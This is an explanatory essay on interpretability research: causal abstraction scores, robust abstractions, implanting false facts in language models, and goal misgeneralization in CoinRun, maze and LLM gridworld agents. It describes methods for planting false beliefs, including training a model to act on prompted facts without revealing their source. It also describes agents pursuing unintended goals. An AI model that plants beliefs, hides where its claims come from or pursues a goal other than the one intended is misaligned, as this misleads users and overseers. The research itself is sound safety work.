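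A perfect score does not guarantee that a state represents the relation being tested. In BERT, an older language model, distributed alignment search found a state with an IIA of 100% for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But the state separated almost perfectly into a record of the first word and a record of the second, so it may not have recorded whether one entailed the other. The search could also raise IIA on an untrained network that performed at chance, once the network's hidden layer was very large. A flexible enough alignment can therefore create some of the fit it is used to measure, a problem similar to the one Chalmers warned about in mappings from rocks to computations.

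### Finding the regions where a description fits

An IIA of 52% means that about half of the swaps succeed, but it doesn't show which ones. Li, Tan and colleagues identify them in *Bucketing the Good Apples* (May 2026). They keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, then swap the state in both directions between every pair. If both swaps turn out as the program predicts, they draw a line between the two inputs. If lines connect every pair in a group, the group is a clique, and the program describes the state exactly within it.

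Suppose ten inputs consist of six affirmative statements and four negated ones, with true and false statements in both groups. The network computes whether the claim inside the sentence is true, stores the result in a state, and applies any "not" afterwards. The researchers' program, however, treats the state as recording whether the whole sentence is true.

Swaps between two affirmative statements succeed because the claim is the whole sentence. Swaps between two negated statements also succeed because the "not" reverses the claim in both. Swaps between the groups always fail. For example, copying the state from "Beijing is in China" into "Rome is not in Spain" makes the network reverse a true claim and answer "false", whereas the program predicts "true". If we count ordered pairs, including each input paired with itself, 6 × 6 + 4 × 4 = 52 of the 100 swaps succeed, so the average is 52%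 even though the fit is exact inside each group.

The same average could come from a much less orderly state. If we leave out self-pairs and ignore order, 21 of the 45 pairs of inputs succeed. If those 21 were scattered at random, the chance of finding even one exact group of six would be less than 0.3%. The average also depends on group size. It would be 50% for two groups of five and 82% for groups of nine and one.

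The boundary between the groups also suggests a better program, with one variable for the claim and another for the "not". If the researchers use this program and swap only the claim, all 100 swaps succeed. So the range over which a state fits depends on the role researchers have in mind. This state fits "the truth of the sentence" in two separate regions and "the truth of the claim inside the sentence" everywhere.

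In real networks, the regions are only nearly exact. Finding the largest clique takes too long in a big graph, and a few stray failures could break up an otherwise coherent region. So Li and colleagues build up groups step by step from well-connected inputs and accept a group if 98% of its pairs are joined by lines. Their method therefore still has a 2% tolerance. They also train a classifier to predict which region a new input belongs to. A check like this is essential because any single input forms a perfect region by itself.

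### What the regions looked like in practice

In their first experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 to evaluate a formula of the form (A and B) or C, where each letter stands for a comparison between tokens in a list. The model reached 99.7% accuracy. They then searched for a state that held the final answer and found a candidate with an IIA of about 78%. Using the swaps, they divided the inputs into two regions, one where A and B were both true and one where they were not.

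The candidate had been tracking only C. When A and B are not both true, C is the final answer, so a state that tracks C can be mistaken for one that tracks the answer. A swap should fail only if C is false in the source (half the time) and the two inputs come from different regions (2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of the time). That gives a failure rate of about 19% and an IIA of 81%, which nearly accounts for the original score.

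The fit in the smaller region means much less. When A and B are both true, the answer is "true" whatever C is, so nothing in the region could show the state to be wrong. The thermometer stuck at 21 degrees fits a room at 21 degrees for the same reason.

Li and colleagues next gave "A and B" its own variable in the program and repeated the procedure, which separated A from B. They concluded that the network computes "(A and B) or C" rather than "(A or C) and (B or C)". The two formulas give the same answer for every input, so testing the network's answers could not have distinguished them.

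In the second experiment, Gemma-2-2B read ten sentences of the form "John fills a cup with beer" and then had to name the person who had filled a particular container. The hypothesis was that a state records the position of the relevant sentence in the list. Only 24% of the pairs of inputs had lines, but the hypothesis worked well when the sentence was among the first three or was the last. Selecting inputs by those four positions gave an IIA of 90%. A classifier using the model's internal features selected inputs with an IIA of 98%, so position alone doesn't fully explain where the hypothesis holds.

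The third experiment looked for a state in Llama-3.1-8B that represents the language people speak in a city, separately from the city's country, continent and other attributes. The best candidate had an IIA of only 14.3%, but about 98% within English-speaking cities and within Spanish-speaking ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the candidate does not represent language in general. The two high scores are weaker evidence than they look, because copying "English" from one English-speaking city to another should leave the answer unchanged, so a state with no information about language would also pass the test. A region is informative only if what the role requires varies within it, as position did in the second experiment.

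Researchers still have to supply the task, the sample of inputs and a first hypothesis, and the published tests mostly involve programs with one variable at a time. Keeping only correctly answered inputs makes sense when the aim is to explain how a network succeeds, but in a study of belief it would remove many of the cases in which a model acts on a false belief.

### Judging by the worst case

A state can have a low average error and still fail badly on a small set of inputs. An alternative, which Geiger and colleagues credit to Beckers and others, is to score an abstraction by its largest error. If that error is taken over every possible input, a state scores well only if it fits the role of a belief even when the input is gibberish.

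Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, a paper that first appeared in October 2025, propose something in between. They look for the map τ from a detailed causal model to a simpler one that solves

min over τ of [max over ρ in B(ε) of the average error of τ under ρ]

Here ρ describes the background conditions under which the system operates, and B(ε) contains all the conditions within a distance ε of those observed. If ε is 0, the map has to work only under the observed conditions. As ε grows, it has to work under a wider range of conditions.

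The same idea applies to the state that is right on 99% of affirmative sentences and 45% of negated ones. Suppose 10% of the observed sentences are negated, but researchers want to guarantee the state's accuracy for any share up to 20%. Its worst-case accuracy is 0.99 − 0.54 × 0.2, or 88.2%, so it fails a 90% threshold that it passes on the observed mix. Researchers could still guarantee 90% accuracy for any share of negated sentences up to one sixth.

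Felekis and colleagues tested their method on small simulated systems, battery manufacturing data and coloured images of digits, but not on language models. In the linear simulations, a map trained without this protection did slightly better when test conditions matched training, but its error grew much faster as conditions changed. On heavily corrupted digit images, the error was 22,201 for the unprotected map, 215 for the protected one and 471 for the best of the other methods. On the battery data, the error was 320 for the unprotected map and 297 for the protected one, a small difference given how much the results varied between runs.

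They also derive a value for ε from the number of samples, chosen so that B(ε) very probably includes the conditions that produced the data. Researchers can measure the range to that extent, but the calculation covers only the risk that the sample was unrepresentative. With enough data, ε shrinks towards zero, even if people will later use the system in ways the data never included. The calculated value also wasn't the best one in practice. On the digit images it was about 62, but a value of 20 reduced the error from 215 to 48, and the test results were needed to find that 20 was better.

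### How deep is an implanted belief?

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measure how closely a belief fits its role across several deliberately different settings. They implanted false facts in language models, mainly Llama 3.3 70B, and asked how far the models treated them like ordinary knowledge. The facts were of four kinds:

| Kind of false fact | Example |
|---|---|
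| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Earlier event | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

They compared three ways of implanting a fact. The first was a persuasive system prompt, and the second edited the model's weights directly. The third, synthetic document finetuning, trained the model on tens of thousands of generated articles, textbook passages and other documents written as if the fact were true.

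To test generality, Slocum and colleagues gave the models tasks in which the fact mattered only indirectly. A model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompted and document-trained models both tended to use the implanted facts, while direct editing mostly failed. To test robustness, the researchers told the models to reason from first principles, or had another model argue with them over four turns. The prompted models often gave up the false claims, while the document-trained models usually kept them, except for some egregiously false ones. A range limited to indirect tasks would therefore have made prompting look about as good as document training.

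The gravity example shows that a model can apply a belief in one task and reject it in another. The document-trained model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified the law as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it.

The internal evidence depended on the choice of probe. A standard truth probe, trained on ordinary facts, usually classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. It did the same for prompted models, even though those models gave up the claims under pressure. Slocum and colleagues then trained a stricter probe on Llama 3.1 8B, using examples that included implanted falsehoods, to find any direction that separated them from true statements. In document-trained models, this probe missed all the false events set after the end of the training data and three of the five set earlier, but it detected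 most of the less plausible claims.

Detection by this probe is weak evidence against belief because, as they put it, "distinguishability does not necessarily imply disbelief". The probe partly relied on how normal a claim seemed, and the generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text. A person can likewise remember that a fact sounded strange and still believe it.

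Comparing implanted facts with ordinary knowledge also suggests a way to measure the tolerance instead of choosing a round number. Researchers could run the same tests on things the model learned in its normal training and require a candidate belief to do about as well. If well-established facts survive a debate 95% of the time, it would be unreasonable to demand 100% from a candidate belief. This method assumes that the model's ordinary knowledge consists of beliefs.

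A measure of belief can also lose its value when developers train models to score well on it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model to believe whatever appeared between two markers in its prompt. They counted a response as a success only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions about facts left out of training, the success rate rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The trained model's beliefs were still weaker under push-back than those of models trained on documents about one fact.

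Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for not citing the prompt, which raised the scores further on some tests. They warn that this makes the scores harder to trust, since the model may have learned only to stop mentioning its source. They separately checked which words the model's middle layers made likely. Words such as "false" and "mistaken" were rare when the model used an implanted fact, which is some evidence that the training changed more than the model's wording.

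### Which regions matter

Suppose researchers had mapped the gravity model completely and found that it relies on the inverse cube law in 95% of physics problems and rejects it in 90% of requests for criticism. To give a single verdict on whether the model believes the law, they would still have to decide how much each setting should count. They could weight the settings by how often each appears in records of the model's use. If 99% of requests were physics problems, the average would strongly favour belief.

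But an input's frequency is a poor guide to its importance. An engineer who wants the model to calculate orbits should care mostly about the physics problems, and an auditor who wants to know whether it can recognise the law as false should care mostly about the requests for criticism, however rare they are. The theories of what sets the range would weight the inputs differently again, for example by the model's training history or present use. The engineer, the auditor and the theories' proponents could all agree on where the belief holds and still disagree about whether the model has it.

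## When does a state count as a goal if training never separated the candidates?

Researchers can compare the reading of a belief with the facts. A goal is neither true nor false, so they have to specify it by what the state makes a system do. A state counts as a goal only if it still directs action towards an outcome when circumstances change. For example, a person whose goal is to catch the 8:15 train takes another road if the usual one is closed and stops hurrying once on board, while someone who walks to the station every morning out of habit may do neither.

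Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, define goals in much this way. A system plans towards an internally represented goal if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Like the conditions for belief, this definition needs a range of inputs over which the system must be consistent. They suspect that training may produce goals that extend well beyond the training data, because a goal with fewer restrictions can be simpler to represent. InstructGPT, an early assistant model, learned to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French.

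### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports the classic experiment on goals that training doesn't separate. The researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a figure starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they lead to reward, and only the coin gave a reward. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

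They then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the monsters and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues an unintended goal. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the moved coin as its example.

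An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. To measure how often, *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with an invisible coin. The agent earned almost the same reward as it had with a visible coin, so it had probably been collecting coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that ignored it would have, so it may have been weakly attracted to the coin.

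"Get to the end" is still ambiguous, because each level ends at a wall. Langosco and colleagues therefore let the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time, so the wall was not its target either.

A second part of the agent had a different preference. The training method uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was next to the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The critic affects the actor only during training, so it fails the use condition once the agent is playing on its own. A researcher who looked only at the critic would miss this and conclude that the goal was to reach the wall.

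"Move right" is hardly an outcome, though. In a post about the project, Koch, Langosco and colleagues describe it as a proxy in the agent's actions, which could not have been identified from any simple feature of the image, such as the coin. An agent could jump over obstacles and keep moving right without predicting where its moves will lead. Such an agent would have no goal in Ngo and colleagues' sense.

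Langosco and colleagues use a looser test. They compare how well a path is explained by an agent pursuing some goal and by a device following a fixed rule for reacting to whatever is in front of it. They applied the test to paths they had constructed on a small grid. The probability that an agent produced the path was 0.9999 for one that led efficiently to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for one that wandered mostly at random. The calculation is impractical for CoinRun itself, and a high probability shows only that a goal describes the path well, whatever produced it.

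### Goals that fit the training and goals that fit the test

Shah and colleagues define goals by behaviour, without requiring the model to represent a goal internally or to have a "desire" to pursue it. A model's behaviour in a given setting is consistent with a goal if one can view the model as performing well at that goal. A goal that fits the training behaviour is a training goal, and one that fits the test behaviour is a test goal. In CoinRun, "collect the coin" and "go to the end" are both training goals, but only "go to the end" is a test goal.

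One of their examples does have an explicit goal inside it. An assistant learns to book flights from Alice's past choices by finding a weight for each of three features:

score = w₁ × cost + w₂ × stops + w₃ × night flight

Alice's true weights on price, stops and night flying are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. Both flights she chose in the training data were non-stop, and the weights 1, −5 and 2 explain these choices equally well. Suppose the assistant learned this second set and has to choose between two non-stop flights, one by day costing 5 units and one by night costing 9. Alice's weights give scores of −5 and −12, so she would fly by day. The assistant's weights give 5 and 11, so it books the more expensive night flight. Anyone could have found the problem before the test by reading the assistant's weights. In a neural network, researchers first have to find the equivalent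 of these weights.

Shah and colleagues also require that the model be able to achieve the intended goal in the test, since otherwise it fails for lack of ability. They count a model as capable of a task if a better prompt, or a little further training compared with learning the task from scratch, would make it perform well. CoinRun therefore meets their definition only if the agent could quickly learn to collect a moved coin.

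This definition permits several training goals but doesn't predict which one a model will pursue. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied that question with 108 agents in simple mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object with a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, and some then learned to reach a second object. In training, the agents never had to choose between objects. In the test, Brown and Young put two objects in each maze, using 276 different pairs, and gave every object a score for each agent such that

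P(agent reaches A before B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, as in a linear probe. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the agent should go to A first about 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the object more often chosen first in 89.7% of the rest, so the preferences were fairly coherent even though training didn't require this.

The agents generally followed shape more than colour, and after learning to pursue the second object they were still somewhat drawn to features of the first. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite preference in another maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. An agent's choice among the goals that fit its training is therefore not random, but a rule such as "shape beats colour" may not carry over to other objects and training methods.

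### Did the agent "want" the coin during training?

The internal state of an agent trained on CoinRun suggests that it did not want the coins, although it collected them throughout training. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained the agent with the coin at the end, then moved the coin and let an expert agent make some of the moves. They also trained two helpers to decide when the expert should take over. One received the image of the game, and the other received only the first agent's activations from its second-to-last layer.

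The helper given the image called the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. The helper given the activations called it 6.1% of the time with a coin and 13.4% without. It seemed to call the expert near ledges, where coins often appeared, whether or not a coin was there. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's internal state probably didn't represent the coin at all.

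This evidence is indirect. Both helpers outperformed the expert playing alone, so the helper with the activations may have done well enough without using any information they contained about the coin. Trinh and colleagues didn't report a probe trained to detect the coin, and an earlier layer might have represented it. When Langosco and colleagues measured which parts of the image influenced their critic, the coin occasionally stood out, though the end wall mattered more. *Understanding RL Vision* describes another CoinRun model with features that detect objects in the game. Failure to detect the coin may therefore be specific to some agents.

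If the agent had no representation of the coin, "it wanted the coin" was false even during training. It seemed true only because nobody had moved the coin then. If someone had, the agent would have run past it.

The agent goes to the end whether or not a coin is there, so the coin doesn't help explain its behaviour. This is a problem for the claim that the agent wanted the coin, but only when the coin was at the end. A goal limited to certain situations is more plausible if some state tracks the target and influences behaviour in those situations.

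Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, found such a state in another of Langosco and colleagues' agents, which had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose, predictions based on three distances in the maze were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting "cheese". The agent was more likely to go for nearby cheese.

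Mini and colleagues also found 11 channels, or grids of activations, that tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced the activations in these channels with ones from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the decision point in 40% of mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Setting a single activation out of 32,768 to a high value often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze. The agent still ignored some edited positions, just as it ignored some real cheese. "It pursues the cheese when the cheese is near enough" is a reasonable description of this agent's goal, which has a limited range.

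The CoinRun agent is better described as having had a different goal throughout, or at least a different disposition. A tendency to move right explains what it did with the coin at the end, with the coin elsewhere and with the wall removed. Whether this tendency counts as a goal depends on whether the agent predicted the results of its moves, which none of these experiments tested.

### Goals in a language model agent

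Unlike the CoinRun agent, a language model can receive its goal in words. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (first released in February 2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B a text map and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The maps were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from no walls to a full maze. The model's moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on the smallest maps and 78.7% of the time on the largest. Rotating a map, reflecting it, or swapping the start and goal squares made no significant difference.

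Arghal and colleagues then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the model's activations. A small neural network identified them with up to 75.7% accuracy, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe on maps of the same size. It found the rough position of the model and the goal but did poorly on walls. They trained another kind of probe to predict the model's next ten moves. The results changed once the model had reasoned about its move:

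| What the probe reads | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the squares | 75% | 60% |
| Next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |

The probe for moves chooses among four directions, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. It predicted sequences of five or more moves better before reasoning than after. Even before reasoning, it got five moves in a row right only 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The model seems to represent a rough map and a vague plan before reasoning, and mainly its next step afterwards.

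If the model has a slightly wrong map, some of its bad moves may be sensible attempts to reach the goal. Arghal and colleagues found that 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true map were optimal on the map decoded from the model. Chance matches weaken this evidence, because any inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look right. Overall, the model's moves fitted the true map better than the decoded map.

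None of these probes directly detects a goal. The map probe detects where the goal square is, which is closer to a belief, and it might work just as well on a model told to avoid that square. To find the goal, researchers could keep the map fixed and change the instruction from "reach the goal square" to "reach the key". A state that represents the model's goal should change with the instruction, and copying that state between the two runs should change where the model goes. When Arghal and colleagues copied activations between runs with different maps, the model's moves changed only if they copied every layer at once.

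They also tested how the model responds to objects that only look like goals. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. It made few bad moves on these maps, but 75% of them were towards the key. On another map, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. On this account, the written instruction and an association from training both influence the model's behaviour, to degrees that vary with what is on the map.

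### The gap between beliefs and actions

If an agent moves away from its stated goal, it may have a false belief, a different goal, or a true belief that it fails to use. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to separate these explanations in October, using the same model on a single map with a key and a locked door. They analysed 3,194 moves. For each one, probes estimated where the model took itself to be, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The researchers also inferred how much the model valued each state from the moves it chose. They define the belief–action gap as

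gap = [highest expected value of any move] − [expected value of the chosen move]

Each action's expected value is its average value over the states the model might be in, weighted by the probe's probabilities. Suppose the probe assigns 80% probability to state A and 20% to state B. Moving up is worth 3 in A and 0 in B, while moving right is worth 1 in A and 4 in B. Moving up then has an expected value of 2.4 and moving right 1.6, so a model that moves right has a gap of 0.8.

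After reasoning, the average gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268, but accuracy in naming the model's exact square also fell, from 34.8% to 13.1%, on states left out of the probe's training. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the model's actions more consistent with its decoded beliefs without making those beliefs more precise.

But a vaguer belief can shrink the gap by itself. In the example, if the probe had assigned all its probability to state A, moving right would have had a gap of 2 instead of 0.8. Okcu and colleagues also report the total expected loss, which compares the chosen move with the best move in each possible state and so includes the loss due to uncertainty. The total fell only from 0.681 to 0.582, and from 0.700 to 0.670 on the states left out of the probes' training. The inferred values are also a weak guide to the model's goals, since they predicted 29.2% of its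 moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, when guessing would get 25%.

Other results are more direct evidence of a gap between belief and action. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then moved that way. The researchers also tracked which move the model favoured as it reasoned, and questioned it about its surroundings at the same points. The favoured move changed 682 times, but any of the model's answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. Changes in what the model reported about its surroundings therefore explain few of the changes in its favoured move.

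Replacing the model's written reasoning with reasoning from another situation usually made it favour the move that fitted that situation. Steering its activations towards a chosen move worked only 3.6% of the time, the same as steering in a random direction. If the model has a state that directs its actions here, this method didn't find it. The written reasoning may partly direct those actions.

### Holding ability fixed

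Researchers can read a truth probe on any statement without asking the model to do anything, but they have to infer a goal mainly from what a system does, and a system can pursue a goal it can't achieve. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to follow an expert around a course. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. This failure is no evidence about whether its goal was to follow the expert or to complete the course.

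The range for a goal therefore has to leave out inputs that the system can't handle. This creates a loophole, because one can defend almost any claim about a goal by attributing the failures to a lack of ability. To close it, researchers have to measure ability separately. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, do this with the formula

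goal-directedness = (actual score − random score)/(score with full use of ability − random score)

In one study, models had to build towers from blocks whose heights they could measure only roughly. The researchers first tested each skill by itself, then calculated how well a model with those skills could do on the whole task. A model scored 1 if it did as well as its skills allowed, even if it measured badly. Most models scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task.

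The same approach can separate two candidate goals that training left together. Suppose an agent has learned to play a game like CoinRun, and researchers want to know whether its goal is the coin or the right-hand end of the level. They need levels in which pursuing one goal well means doing badly at the other, so a coin on the direct route to the end is no use. Each goal predicts different behaviour:

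| Test level | If the goal is the coin | If the goal is the right-hand end |
|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end, as in training | Goes to the end and gets the coin | Goes to the end and gets the coin |
| Coin on a platform off the main route | Leaves the route to get the coin | Goes past it |
| Coin to the left of the start | Turns left | Goes right |
| Coin to the left, with the shortest way blocked | Takes a detour to the coin | Goes right |
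| No coin | Searches or wanders | Goes to the end as usual |

The first row tests whether the agent can still play, and the fourth tests whether it is pursuing an outcome or just moving towards a yellow shape.

The researchers could measure the agent's ability to get the coin by briefly retraining a copy of it on levels with coins in random places. They should give a new agent the same brief training, because if the new agent does equally well, the retraining has taught the skill instead of revealing it. To measure how often the original agent gets the coin by accident, they could run it with the coin invisible.

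Suppose the original agent gets 14% of the coins off the main route, and 10% when they are invisible. If the retrained copy gets 90%, the agent's score for pursuing the coin is (14 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 0.05, so the coin is almost certainly not its goal. If the copy gets only 15%, the score is (14 − 10)/(15 − 10), or 0.8, and the agent may be trying to get the coin but failing. The second score depends on differences of a few percentage points, so it would take many more levels to make it reliable, and easier platforms would give a clearer answer.

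The researchers should score the end in the same way, because a low score for the coin doesn't show that the end is the goal. They should also look for an internal state that tracks the coin. If they find one, they can replace its value with the value it has in a level where the coin is somewhere else. The agent should then head for the new position if it is pursuing the coin, and carry on as before if it is pursuing the end.

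If the score for the coin is around 0.5, the agent might be choosing at random or pursuing the coin only in some circumstances. The researchers could then check, as they did for the agent in the cheese maze, whether features of the level, such as the distance to the coin, predict the agent's choice. If some features do, the coin may be a goal only in certain circumstances, and those features would show which ones.
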